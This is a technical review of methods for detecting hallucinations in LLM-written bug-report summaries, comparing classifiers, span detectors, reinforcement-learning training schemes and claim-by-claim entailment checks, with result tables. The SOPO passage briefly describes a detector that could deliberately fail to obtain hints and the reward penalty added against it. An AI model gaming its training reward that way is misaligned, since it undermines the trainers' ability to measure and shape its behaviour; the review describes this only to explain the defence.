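| Mini-LLaMA (1.1B) | Fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.723 | 0.662 |
| Ministral-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| LLaMA-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.802 |
| Ministral-3B | Zero-shot | 0.679 | 0.212 | 0.484 |
| Ministral-3B | Few-shot | 0.661 | 0.270 | 0.454 |
| Ministral-3B | Chain-of-thought | 0.639 | 0.224 | 0.477 |
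| Mistral-7B | Zero-shot | 0.427 | 0.072 | 0.218 |
| Mistral-7B | Few-shot | 0.308 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Mistral-7B | Chain-of-thought | 0.457 | 0.168 | 0.205 |
| LLaMA-8B | Zero-shot | 0.480 | 0.230 | 0.277 |
| LLaMA-8B | Few-shot | 0.550 | 0.407 | 0.295 |
| LLaMA-8B | Chain-of-thought | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.182 |

Fine-tuning clearly helps these models. Ministral-3B has the best scores on all three tasks, but its lead over the two larger models is small. Its report-level accuracy is 0.898 and LLaMA-8B's is 0.892, a difference of about eight summaries in a test set of 1,354. With one result per model, the order could easily change if the training were repeated. It is safer to conclude that a 3B model did about as well as the larger ones, which is useful because it can run on cheaper hardware.

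The paper's text doesn't always match its results. It states that every fine-tuned model scored above 0.8 on all three tasks, but Mini-LLaMA scored 0.723 for sections and 0.662 for error types. The discussion gives the best model's accuracy as 0.892 and its section micro-F1 as 0.839, but those are LLaMA-8B's scores. The best model, Ministral-3B, scored 0.898 and 0.846. The paper also lists a comparison with prompting as future work, although the results already include one. These errors look like leftovers from an earlier draft, and they don't affect the main findings.

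The results by section show where Ministral-3B is reliable:

| Section | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 0.935 | 0.851 | 0.891 |
| Actual behaviour | 0.989 | 0.656 | 0.789 |
| Expected behaviour | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.806 |

When the classifier flags a section, it is nearly always right. But it misses about a third of the faulty sections on actual and expected behaviour, so the lack of a flag there is only weak evidence that the section is correct. Nirujan and colleagues suggest that steps are easier because they have a clearer structure. The mix of planted errors may also contribute. All the reorderings are in the steps, and the classifier finds most of them. It misses most removals, which make up 36% of the errors planted in the steps but half of those in the other two sections.

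The report-level score hides a similar weakness. From the accuracy and macro-F1, we can estimate that Ministral-3B correctly flagged about 435 faulty summaries, passed about 780 clean ones and got 138 wrong. Because it rarely flags a clean section, most of those 138 must be faulty summaries that it passed as clean. It therefore missed more than a fifth of the faulty summaries.

This calculation also suggests that the test set contains only about 570 planted errors, although 20% of the 3,800 would be 760. Nirujan and colleagues may have left out examples where the planting failed, but they don't say so.

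The type score needs a similar adjustment. The F1 is 0.976 for additions, 0.525 for removals and 0.924 for reorderings, so the macro-F1 over the three error types is 0.808 instead of the reported 0.836. The reported figure matches if the average includes a fourth class, presumably "no error", with an F1 of about 0.92.

The prompted baselines are easy to beat. Mistral-7B with a few-shot prompt and LLaMA-8B with a chain-of-thought prompt both had an accuracy of about 0.42, roughly what flagging every summary would achieve. None of the prompted models had more than 8 billion parameters.

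Prompting works much better with stronger models. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same set of planted errors, with one solved example in the prompt. Qwen3-8B caught 40% of the faulty texts and passed 80% of the clean ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught 88% and passed 92%. The bug report baselines therefore show that small open models need fine-tuning for this task, but they provide little evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

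### Two faulty sections but only one error type

The full cookie summary has an added step and a missing expectation. Suppose the three heads give these probabilities:

| Head | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Report | Hallucinated 0.97 |
| Section | Steps 0.94, actual behaviour 0.04, expected behaviour 0.61 |
| Error type | Addition 0.68, removal 0.27, reordering 0.03, no error 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the steps and the expected behaviour and gives the error type as "addition". This is correct for the steps, but for the expected behaviour it would lead the developer to look for an invented claim in a section that reads "Not specified". The 0.27 for removal may indicate a second error, but the output doesn't show which section it affects. The heads can also contradict each other, for example if the report head returns "clean" while the section head flags the steps.

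The section head might not flag both sections when a summary has errors in two. No training or test summary had more than one planted error, so the model may have learned that an error in the steps makes an error elsewhere unlikely, and the scores don't measure how it handles two. Each example in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, also has only one planted error of a single type.

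Real summaries often contain more than one faulty section. In Nirujan and colleagues' pilot, 289 of the 480 segments were faulty, if the percentages do refer to segments. Each of the 160 summaries had three segments, so even if every summary had at least one faulty segment, the other 129 would have to fall in at least 65 summaries. At least 40% of the summaries therefore had two or three faulty sections, and the classifier can't fully describe such a summary unless all its errors are of the same type.

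A better design would have a separate type head for each section, with the options "none", "addition" and "removal", plus "reordering" for the steps. For the cookie summary, it could return "addition" for the steps and "removal" for the expected behaviour. The verdict on the whole summary would follow from the three answers, so it could never contradict them. This would need training examples with several errors, which the existing pipeline could produce by altering more than one field. *HalluScope* (2026), a detector for answers about images, similarly marks each wrong span and gives it its own type.

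### Detectors that write out their findings

Other detectors have a language model write its findings as text. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to produce an error type, the affected span and a corrected version. The output always pairs the error type with the span it describes.

HAD has eleven error types. One is omission, for which the model quotes the missing words from the source. In one example, the source describes Sophie as exhausted after a long day at school, but the output describes her only as exhausted, so the model reports "after a long day at school" as the span. For the cookie summary, it could quote "it should stay ticked", which the developer needs to restore.

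However, HAD can report only one span per text, so it could report the missing expectation or the added step, but not both. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the text into smaller units first. A structured summary is already split into sections, so running HAD on each one would at least allow one finding per section.

The training data contain about 90,000 examples, with errors inserted by GPT-4o. On a test set of 2,248 texts, half of them faulty, the 14B model gave the right yes-or-no verdict 89.1% of the time and the right error type 83.1% of the time. The spans it marked had a word-level F1 of 0.76. GPT-4o, given two solved examples, got 63.1% of the verdicts and 40.3% of the types right.

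The breakdown by type implies a type accuracy of 76.2%, which doesn't match these totals, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the same breakdown, the model recognises 67% of omissions, which is promising but equally uncertain.

Bai and colleagues' model, InFi-Checker, checks a summary sentence by sentence. For each sentence, it writes out the supporting passages from the source and assesses whether they are sufficient. It then gives an error type and a reason, with a correction if the sentence is wrong. It can therefore report the location and type of several errors in one summary. Bai and colleagues trained two 8B models on 15,660 examples based on news and Wikipedia articles.

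InFi-Checker's six error types include wrong entities, reversed logical relations and unsupported additions, but not omissions. It could mark "clear the cache" as an unsupported addition, but it has no type for the missing expectation.

The better of the two InFi-Checker models, based on Qwen3-8B, achieved a balanced accuracy of 92.3%, the average of its accuracies on the six error types and on clean texts. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 64.7%. On a stricter score that also requires labelling the faulty and correct sentences accurately, InFi-Checker reached 87.7%, so when it identified the right error type, it usually identified the right sentence too.

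Its results were lower on errors from other sources. When DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors in the test set, balanced accuracy fell to 81.5%. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries written by models and labelled by people, it was 38.7%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. This measure is harsh because many FRANK summaries contain several types of error and the models tend to name only one. The classifier's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary contained an error had a higher balanced accuracy of 80.8%.

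Much of InFi-Checker's performance depends on writing out the evidence and reasons. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.9% with the full format but only 20.6% when Bai and colleagues trained it to give just the label. Guessing among seven options would give 14.3%. The bug report classifier also outputs only labels, yet it scores above 0.8 on all three tasks. The two studies differ in their data, models and training, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the errors planted in bug reports may be easier to spot.

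Bai and colleagues also trained Longformer, a small classifier for long texts, on their data to test whether superficial clues could explain their results. It scored only 25.7%, and they conclude that such clues are not enough. This is weak evidence because the classifier recognised just 0.4% of the clean texts. It had barely learned the task, so it might have missed clues that a larger model would find.

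Writing so much text also takes time and can introduce formatting errors. InFi-Checker takes 34 to 38 seconds per summary, and 5% to 7% of its outputs break the required format, so a program can't process them. A classifier with prediction heads needs only one pass through the text and always returns a correctly formatted answer, which is an advantage for a bug tracker that handles thousands of reports.

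A third design keeps the heads but links their answers more closely to individual words. *HalluciNot* (Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3B model with LoRA to score both the whole response and each token. The model takes the source documents, the prompt and the response as input.

The program then combines the token scores into a score for each sentence, using the maximum, the average or the share above a threshold. Averaging can hide a short error. Suppose a 15-token sentence contains the error "clear the cache", whose three tokens score 0.9 each, while the other twelve score 0.1. The maximum is 0.9 but the average is 0.26, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program would flag the sentence if it used the maximum but not the average.

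The same calculation could give a score for each section of a bug report, and the developer could see which words caused the flag. But the model doesn't distinguish additions from removals or reorderings, and scores for words in the response can't directly show what is missing from it.

| Detector | Place | Error types | Several errors, each with its own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nirujan and colleagues | Section | 3, including removal | No |
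| Xu and colleagues | One span | 11, including omission | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Sentence | 6, without omission | Yes, one per sentence |
| Paudel and colleagues | Token and sentence | None of these kinds | No |

### Does joint training improve detection?

Nirujan and colleagues argue that learning the three tasks together provides "richer signals" for detecting errors. Testing this would require a comparison with separate models for each task, trained on the same data, which they don't report. Their scores show that one classifier can do all three tasks, but not that each task benefits from being learned with the others.

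*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a detector both to judge a claim and to answer questions about the facts in it. Adding the questions raised the detector's score from 77.5 to 79.6 on one dataset and from 79.4 to 80.9 on another. The gains are modest, and answering questions is a different task from naming a section or an error type.

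Xu and colleagues come closer to the bug report design. They trained a second version of their 14B model on the same data with the same settings, but replaced the eleven error types with a yes-or-no label. Both versions marked the span and wrote a correction, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning the types.

| Test | With types | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|
| Their own test set, accuracy | 89.1 | 87.8 |
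| Their own test set, span F1 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| HaluEval question answering, accuracy | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval summaries, accuracy | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| FactCHD, factual questions, F1 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| FaithBench summaries, balanced accuracy | 51.9 | 57.7 |

Learning error types helped on the team's own test set and on factual questions, but it made detection worse on both sets of summaries and the marked spans slightly less accurate. A summary detector that also names the type of error could therefore be somewhat less accurate at deciding whether a summary contains a hallucination.

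Bai and colleagues found a large benefit from training with error types. The full Qwen version had an average macro-F1 of 84 on six outside datasets, compared with 70 for a version trained with only two labels. The untrained model reached 74 when prompted for a yes-or-no answer, so training with two labels made it worse. But the two-label version also seems to have lost the written evidence and reasons. The model depended heavily on writing these out, so the error types may account for only part of the difference.

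Joint training could therefore help or hurt the bug report classifier. Comparing it with three separately trained versions of Ministral-3B would show which, and training them with LoRA would take little compute. If the separate versions did better, developers would have to weigh that gain against running three models instead of one.

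## Detectors that mark the wrong words

The bug report classifier flags whole sections, so a developer who sees a flag on the steps still has to work out which step is wrong. A span detector marks the specific words that are wrong, and an ordinary program can then look up which section they are in. Marking the right words is harder than flagging the right section.

### Scoring each word or quoting the error

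Span detectors come in two main designs. One is a token classifier, such as the one by Paudel and colleagues, which scores how likely each token of the summary is to be unsupported. A program can then keep the tokens that score above a threshold and join neighbouring ones into spans, rather than combining the scores by sentence.

Suppose the classifier gives "clear" 0.92, "the" 0.44 and "cache" 0.88, and every other token in the cookie summary less than 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the program marks "clear" and "cache" as two separate spans, where a person would mark "clear the cache" as one error. The two spans cover 10 of the phrase's 15 characters, so the character-overlap F1 is 0.80, but the exact span-F1 is 0. A threshold of 0.4 would join the spans but might mark more correct words in other summaries.

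Wrong tokens are rare, so a classifier can get a low training loss by giving every token a low score. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) counter this by giving wrong tokens more weight. If 3 of 60 tokens are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 57/60, or 0.95, and each correct one gets 3/60, or 0.05, so both groups have a total weight of 2.85.

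The detectors were tested mainly on solutions to mathematical problems. On one benchmark, training raised the smallest model's token-level F1 on faulty solutions from 0.10 to 0.64. But in error-free solutions, the share of tokens it correctly left unmarked fell from 98.9% to 94.8%. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about three tokens in an error-free summary of 60 tokens.

A generative detector, such as HAD, instead writes out the faulty words. For the cookie summary, it might return the string "clear the cache" with the type "unsupported addition", or an empty list if it finds nothing wrong. A program then searches the summary for the string to find its position.

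This search can fail in two ways. The model may misquote the summary, for example as "clearing the cache". Min and colleagues used quoted errors to label their training data. They had a language model revise each misquote until it matched the text, which recovered 98.1% of them. The quoted words may also occur more than once. "Restart" appears in both the steps and the actual behaviour, so a detector that returns only "restart" hasn't identified the section. Running the detector on one section at a time would solve this.

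### From marked words to section flags

The summaries in the pilot by Nirujan and colleagues have fixed headings, which a program can use to record where each section begins and ends. If the cookie summary is a single string with one line per section, each starting with its heading and a colon, the positions are:

| Section | Characters |
|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 1–107 |
| Actual behaviour | 109–163 |
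| Expected behaviour | 165–197 |

The simplest rule is to flag every section that contains any part of a marked span. The words "clear the cache" occupy characters 84 to 98, in the steps section, so the program flags that section. It doesn't flag the expected behaviour section, because the error there is an omission.

This rule tolerates imprecise boundaries. A detector that marks only "the cache" still produces the right section flag.

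However, one small false span is enough to flag a whole section. Suppose the detector marks "clear the cache" and also the correct word "unticked". Of the 23 marked characters, 15 belong to the error, so the character-overlap F1 for the added step is still fairly high, at 0.79. But the program now flags two sections, and the developer has to recheck one that was fine.

The risk of flagging a clean summary grows with the number of sections. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of marking a false span in each clean section, it will flag 14% of clean summaries with three sections and 40% of those with ten, the number of headings in the San Francisco emergency summaries.

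A program could ignore spans below a minimum length, such as ten characters. This would remove the false flag on "unticked", but it would also hide a wrong version number, which can matter more in a bug report than a wrong sentence. Requiring a higher score from the token classifier avoids that problem but will miss errors that the classifier flags with low confidence.

### The two designs on the same data

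*Beyond Document Grounding* compares both designs, trained on the same data. Its generative detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, has 2 billion parameters, and its token classifier, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, has 307 million. The training data combines the planted errors described earlier with two existing datasets, RAGTruth and PsiloQA. In RAGTruth, people marked errors that language models had made in summaries, answers and short articles. PsiloQA consists of questions and answers based on Wikipedia in 14 languages.

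The table gives results on 10,698 test answers. The verdict column shows the generative detector's F1 for deciding whether an answer contains any error.

| Source | Generative: precision | Generative: recall | Generative: span-F1 | Generative: verdict F1 | Token classifier: span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs (software guides) | 0.889 | 0.844 | 0.866 | 0.984 | 0.751 |
| Wikipedia | 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.974 | 0.708 |
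| Research papers | 0.752 | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.942 | 0.579 |
| PsiloQA | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.966 | 0.714 |
| Tool output | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.907 | 0.588 |
| Code | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.835 | 0.508 |
| RAGTruth | 0.601 | 0.548 | 0.574 | 0.818 | 0.528 |
| All | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.689 | 0.921 | 0.642 |

The generative detector scores higher than the token classifier on every source, but its design may not be the reason. It has over six times as many parameters and accepts up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the token classifier. Code and tool output often need the longer limit. Its lead is between 0.09 and 0.17 on the five new sources, but only 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.02 on PsiloQA.

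Results from a second generative detector support this doubt. Kovács and colleagues used the same prompt to train LFM2.5-8B-A1B, an 8B model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. It scored 0.650 overall and 0.507 on code, almost the same as the token classifier, so quoting the errors does not by itself explain the 2B model's lead.

The detectors are much better at recognising that an answer contains an error than at marking the error itself. The 2B model's verdict F1 is 0.921, while its span-F1 is 0.689. Section flags would probably score in between, since they need to identify the right part of the text but not the exact characters. Kovács and colleagues didn't measure this.

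The lowest score is on RAGTruth, where the errors are real and people marked them. Unfamiliar material can't fully explain the low score, because the training data included other RAGTruth examples. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, and people may disagree about where an error begins and ends. Either way, the scores above 0.8 on READMEs and Wikipedia are a poor guide to performance on real summaries.

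In code, the hardest errors look valid. A wrong field name or condition may exist elsewhere in the project and may be the only wrong part of a long block. In tool output, a typical error is a single wrong version, count, filename or status in a fluent answer. Bug reports contain many such details.

### Prompted models mark too much

Kovács and colleagues also tested two large open models without training them for the task. On code, both found many of the errors but marked far more correct text than wrong text.

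| Detector on code | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B), general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 | 0.655 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B), prompt written for code | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 | 0.700 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt written for code | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth-style text | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 | 0.684 |
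| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.835 |

A precision of 0.13 means that 87 of every 100 marked characters are correct code. The prompted models usually went wrong on newly written lines, which they often treated as fabricated because they were new. A fix to a program has to contain code that the old version lacked, so a detector must check whether the new lines follow from the request and fit the project. The prompt written for code told Nemotron more about the task but raised precision by only two points.

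Their verdict scores look better than they are. About half of the code answers contain an error, so flagging every answer would score 0.67. The general Nemotron prompt scores below that, and the other two score only slightly above it. MiniCheck-7B, one of four further detectors that judge only the whole answer, flagged essentially every answer, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00.

gpt-oss-120b did much better on ordinary documents, with a span-F1 of 0.666 on READMEs, 0.658 on Wikipedia and 0.602 on research papers, compared with 0.331 on tool output. On research papers it beat the trained token classifier. Bug report summaries fall between these cases, since they are prose full of technical details. The results are weak evidence about the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, which Kovács and colleagues didn't test.

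A developer who used the Nemotron spans to flag sections would probably flag nearly every section of a long answer. A detector that misses a few errors but marks little correct text would be more helpful for this use.

Training a detector on the wrong kind of text doesn't solve the problem. LettuceDetect-large, a token classifier that two of the same researchers released in 2025, detected hallucinations well in answers based on documents, but on code its precision was as low as that of the prompted models.

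### Naming the type of each span

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B also labels each span with one of the benchmark's three categories (such as unsupported addition) and one of 13 subcategories (such as number, identifier or behaviour). Its overall span-F1 is 0.689 ignoring these labels, 0.585 when the category must be right, and 0.468 when the subcategory must be right.

These figures also show how often the detector names the type correctly. If C is the number of correctly marked characters, M the number that the detector marked and A the number that the annotators marked, then

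F1 = 2C / (M + A)

Requiring the right type lowers C but leaves M and A unchanged, so the category was right for about 85% (0.585 / 0.689) of the correctly marked text. The subcategory was right for 68%. Some subcategory mistakes hardly matter because the subcategories overlap. "Clear the cache" could be an invented behaviour, an unsupported claim or an elaboration, and the developer would delete it in any case.

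The token classifier only separates supported from unsupported text, so Kovács and colleagues added a second model that compares each span with descriptions of the types. When they gave this model the annotators' spans, it chose the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64%. When they gave it the spans that the token classifier found, typed span-F1 was only 0.461 for categories and 0.315 for subcategories.

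The test on given spans leaves out most of the difficulty because it contains no missed errors and no false spans, and any type assigned to a false span would be wrong. Even with a category accuracy of 82%, the typed F1 would be about 0.53 at best if the text were found with an F1 of 0.642.

The actual score of 0.461 is lower still, which implies that the category was right for only about 72% of the wrong text that the classifier found. Imprecise boundaries may explain part of this, since "cache" alone gives the second model less information than "clear the cache". The measures also differ in that accuracy counts every span equally, while F1 counts characters and so gives long spans more weight.

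The types don't include removal or reordering, so this detector can't replace the bug report classifier's error type head.

### Rewarding the detector for overlap

The detectors described so far learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a generative model to reproduce the annotators' list of spans token by token. The training data contain no reasoning, so the model doesn't learn to reason its way to the list. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes out its reasoning and a list of spans, and a program rewards it according to how well its spans match the annotators'.

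In a preliminary test, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering didn't improve its first answer. But the best of many sampled answers was much better with reasoning than without. This suggested that the model could sometimes reason its way to the right spans, and that reinforcement learning could make it do so more often.

The reward is the span-F1. If the text has no errors, an empty list earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same example several times and compares the rewards within that group. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

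advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a cookie summary whose only error is the added step.

| Spans in the answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "clear the cache" | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| "the cache" | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| None | 0 | −0.98 |
| "restart" | 0 | −0.98 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. Unlike supervised training on a single correct list, it still reinforces the incomplete span.

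Su and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward learned to return empty lists too often, which kept precision high but lowered recall. An empty list earns the full reward on a clean text. On a faulty text, the model has to find the right characters, and a wrong guess earns no more than an empty list.

Reducing the reward for clean texts doesn't help. If four attempts at a clean summary earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Halving the rewards halves both their distances from the mean and the standard deviation those distances are divided by, so the advantages stay the same. Su and colleagues therefore halve the advantages of clean examples after calculating them, a method they call class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO).

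A 7B model trained and tested on RAGTruth reached an average span-F1 across the dataset's three tasks of 0.501 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.542 with GRPO and 0.559 with CAPO. CAPO raised recall from 0.473 to 0.512 but lowered precision from 0.649 to 0.629. For a 14B model, the gain over supervised fine-tuning was smaller, from 0.554 to 0.583.

Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score on summaries alone from 0.441 to about 0.51. CAPO and GRPO performed about the same, at 0.509 and 0.512. GPT-5, prompted to reason, scored 0.365 on the same summaries. Its recall was 0.684, but its precision was 0.249 because it marked too much correct text, as the prompted models did on code.

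In one RAGTruth task, a language model writes a short article about a business from a structured record with fields for its address, opening hours, services and reviews. One article stated that a restaurant offered "catering services", which the record didn't list. Before training, the 7B detector repeated the claim as if it were in the record and returned an empty list of unsupported phrases. After training, it marked exactly those two words.

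Su and colleagues describe the trained model's reasoning as systematic and faithful, but this example only weakly supports that. The model's explanation calls the phrase suspicious and suggests a possible "typo or misinterpretation", but never clearly states that the record has no catering field, so it is less convincing than the answer. They also report a common mistake with fields, in which the model makes errors when converting opening hours from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock.

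### Hints for errors the model never finds

The comparison within a group only works if some attempts score higher than others. When every attempt at a difficult example earns 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding an 80B teacher model that gives hints during training.

The teacher has the correct answer but must not reveal it. It points out the step where the detector's reasoning went wrong and asks a question about the source. If the detector accepted all the steps in the cookie summary, the teacher might ask what the user did between ticking the box and restarting. The detector then tries again, for up to six attempts in total. When an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher responds only 60% of the time, to keep the detector from depending on hints.

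The detector could exploit this by failing on purpose to get a hint. To prevent that, Dong and colleagues average the reward over all the attempts and then multiply it by

1 − 0.2 × (number of attempts − 1)

A detector that first returns an empty list and then finds "clear the cache" receives an average reward of 0.5, which the penalty reduces to 0.4. Marking only "the cache" on the first attempt earns 0.75. Still, the hint gives the model a nonzero reward to learn from where it would otherwise have received 0. After training, the detector answers once, without hints.

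Dong and colleagues compared their 4B detector with others on RAGTruth, and the table shows the span-F1 scores. They recalculated the overall scores of Su and colleagues' detectors from pooled counts because the original averages weighted each task equally.

| Detector | Summaries | Question answering | Articles from records | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prompted | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.518 |
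| LettuceDetect-large | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | 0.509 | 0.564 | 0.604 | 0.569 |
| Su and colleagues, 14B | 0.576 | 0.548 | 0.626 | 0.583 |
| 4B, supervised | 0.523 | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.587 |
| 4B, GRPO | 0.532 | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.602 |
| 4B, CAPO | 0.532 | 0.601 | 0.637 | 0.604 |
| 4B, SOPO | 0.557 | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.633 |

SOPO has the best overall score. The four 4B detectors started from the same model, so they give the fairest comparison. Reinforcement learning alone added less than two points to supervised fine-tuning, and the hints added about three more. When Dong and colleagues ran the finished detectors ten times each, SOPO's average lead over CAPO was 0.036, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.058. However, they selected these runs by span-F1 and didn't repeat the training, so the true uncertainty is larger.

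The older LettuceDetect-large beats both of Su and colleagues' detectors overall, even though it is a token classifier that writes no reasoning. It is strongest at question answering. On summaries, it is far behind every detector trained by reinforcement learning, so the extra computation for reasoning is easier to justify there.

The kind of hint affected the detector's score. Hints with the teacher's analysis but not the question gave an overall span-F1 of 0.595, slightly worse than GRPO with no teacher. Hints with only the question gave 0.623. When the teacher could reveal facts from the answer, the detector earned almost the same reward in training but scored only 0.617 on the test, probably because it had learned to rely on details that were missing there.

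Some of the hardest examples were texts with a single wrong span, because the detectors tended to mark correct text as well. SOPO averaged 0.584 on these and GRPO averaged 0.559. A summary with one added step also has a single wrong span, so false flags on correct sections would remain a problem.

Detectors that mark error spans more accurately aren't always better at deciding whether a summary contains any error. On that decision, the supervised 4B detector had an F1 of 0.736, compared with 0.719 for SOPO and 0.695 for GRPO. SOPO raised fewer false alarms than the supervised detector, with a precision of 0.810 against 0.763, but it found only 64.7% of the faulty summaries, compared with 71.1%. A section flag also depends on whether the detector marks anything in that part of the text. Developers who mainly need section flags may therefore gain little from reinforcement learning, and should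 compare the detectors on sections before committing to the extra training.

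## Checking a summary piece by piece against its source

The detectors described so far learned from thousands of summaries with labelled errors. A checker that works piece by piece needs no section labels. It splits the summary into small pieces, finds the part of the source relevant to each one, tests whether that part supports the piece, and reports the pieces that fail. Because it records where each piece came from, it can also name the section.

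The test usually uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely one text is to support another, contradict it or do neither. Such models already exist for general text, so a developer can apply one to bug reports without training it further.

Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that checking summaries in segments caught more faulty ones than scoring each summary as a whole. They tested HHEM, a small model that scores how consistent a text is with its source, on the summaries in HaluEval. A single score for the whole summary caught only 32% of the faulty ones, because most sentences in a faulty summary are correct and keep the score high. They then split each summary into segments, retrieved source text for each segment, and flagged the summary if any segment scored low. This caught 53% to 54%, but the share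 of clean summaries that passed fell from 79% to 69%, since every extra segment is another chance of a false alarm. On HaluEval's short answers, a similar method caught fewer errors than HHEM alone (54% against 67%), so splitting seems to help mainly when there is a lot of correct text around the error.

### The cookie summary, clause by clause

Suppose the user's report consists of three sentences:

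1. I opened Settings, chose Privacy, ticked "Delete cookies on close" and restarted.
2. The box was then unticked.
3. It should have stayed ticked.

A program splits the summary at commas and full stops and turns each piece into a full sentence. For each piece, it picks the closest sentence in the report and passes the pair to an entailment model. The scores below are invented.

| Section | Piece | Closest sentence | Supports | Contradicts | Leaves open |
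|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | The user opened Settings | 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steps | The user chose Privacy | 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steps | The user ticked "Delete cookies on close" | 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steps | The user cleared the cache | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Steps | The user restarted | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Actual behaviour | The box is unticked after the restart | 2 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
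| Expected behaviour | Not specified | None | – | – | – |

If the program flags every piece with a support score below 0.5, it flags "clear the cache" and reports the steps section as affected. It would miss this added step if it flagged only contradictions, because nothing in the report contradicts it.

"Not specified" needs special treatment because it is a statement about the report, not the browser. No single sentence supports it, so a program that tested it like the other pieces would flag it every time, even when the user never mentioned a browser. A program that skipped it would miss cases where the user did mention one and the summary left it out. The program can only find those omissions by checking in the other direction, from the report to the summary. The method also misses reordered steps, since each step is still supported on its own.

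### Pieces that are too large or too small

If a piece contains several claims, a checker can accept the whole piece when the source supports only one of them. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly in claims that the system had failed to split. An example in *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. The claim is that SriLankan Airlines operates an all-Airbus fleet except for its discontinued air taxi service. The source confirms that the airline abandoned the air taxis but contains nothing about the rest of the fleet.

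Very small pieces lose their context. If a program shortens "the box is unticked after the restart" to "the box is unticked", the piece is also true of the moment before the user ticked the box. A summary that got the timing wrong could then pass the check. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the small pieces to find evidence but rescoring that evidence against the full claim.

Oomen and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They have GPT-4o split a summary into pieces close to whole sentences or clauses and replace pronouns with names, so that each piece makes sense alone. The prompt also includes the source, which helps with the pronouns but could let the model correct a faulty claim before it is checked. They instruct the model to stay as close as possible to the original sentences.

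Claims that the source directly confirms or denies then go to two small checkers, and the system rejects a claim only if both find it unsupported. For claims that need reasoning, GPT-4o lists the relevant facts and works through them step by step. Across five datasets, the final verdicts averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o judging the whole summary and 76.1% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained 7B model that also gives a single verdict. The average fell to 67.2% when every claim went to the small checkers.

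*MiniCheck* (2024) also reports a lack of benefit from splitting. Claims typically broke down into two to four facts each, so checking took two to four times as long. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and results for smaller checkers were mixed. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. But these comparisons only cover yes-or-no verdicts. Splitting still helps a developer who needs to know which step to delete, even if the verdicts are no more accurate.

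### Claims that disappear during extraction

Some systems convert a summary into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (user, cleared, cache). Triples are easy to compare with a database, and each verdict applies to one explicit fact. But the conversion can drop a faulty claim before it is checked.

*MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the pieces of a statement overlap an error, using 295 medical statements with one planted error each. When the statements were split into clauses with simple punctuation and conjunction rules, at least one clause overlapped the error in 99.7% of cases. The paper's own triple extractor, which looks for medical entities and the relations between them, produced an overlapping triple in only 59.3% of cases, and in 44% when the error was in the relation itself.

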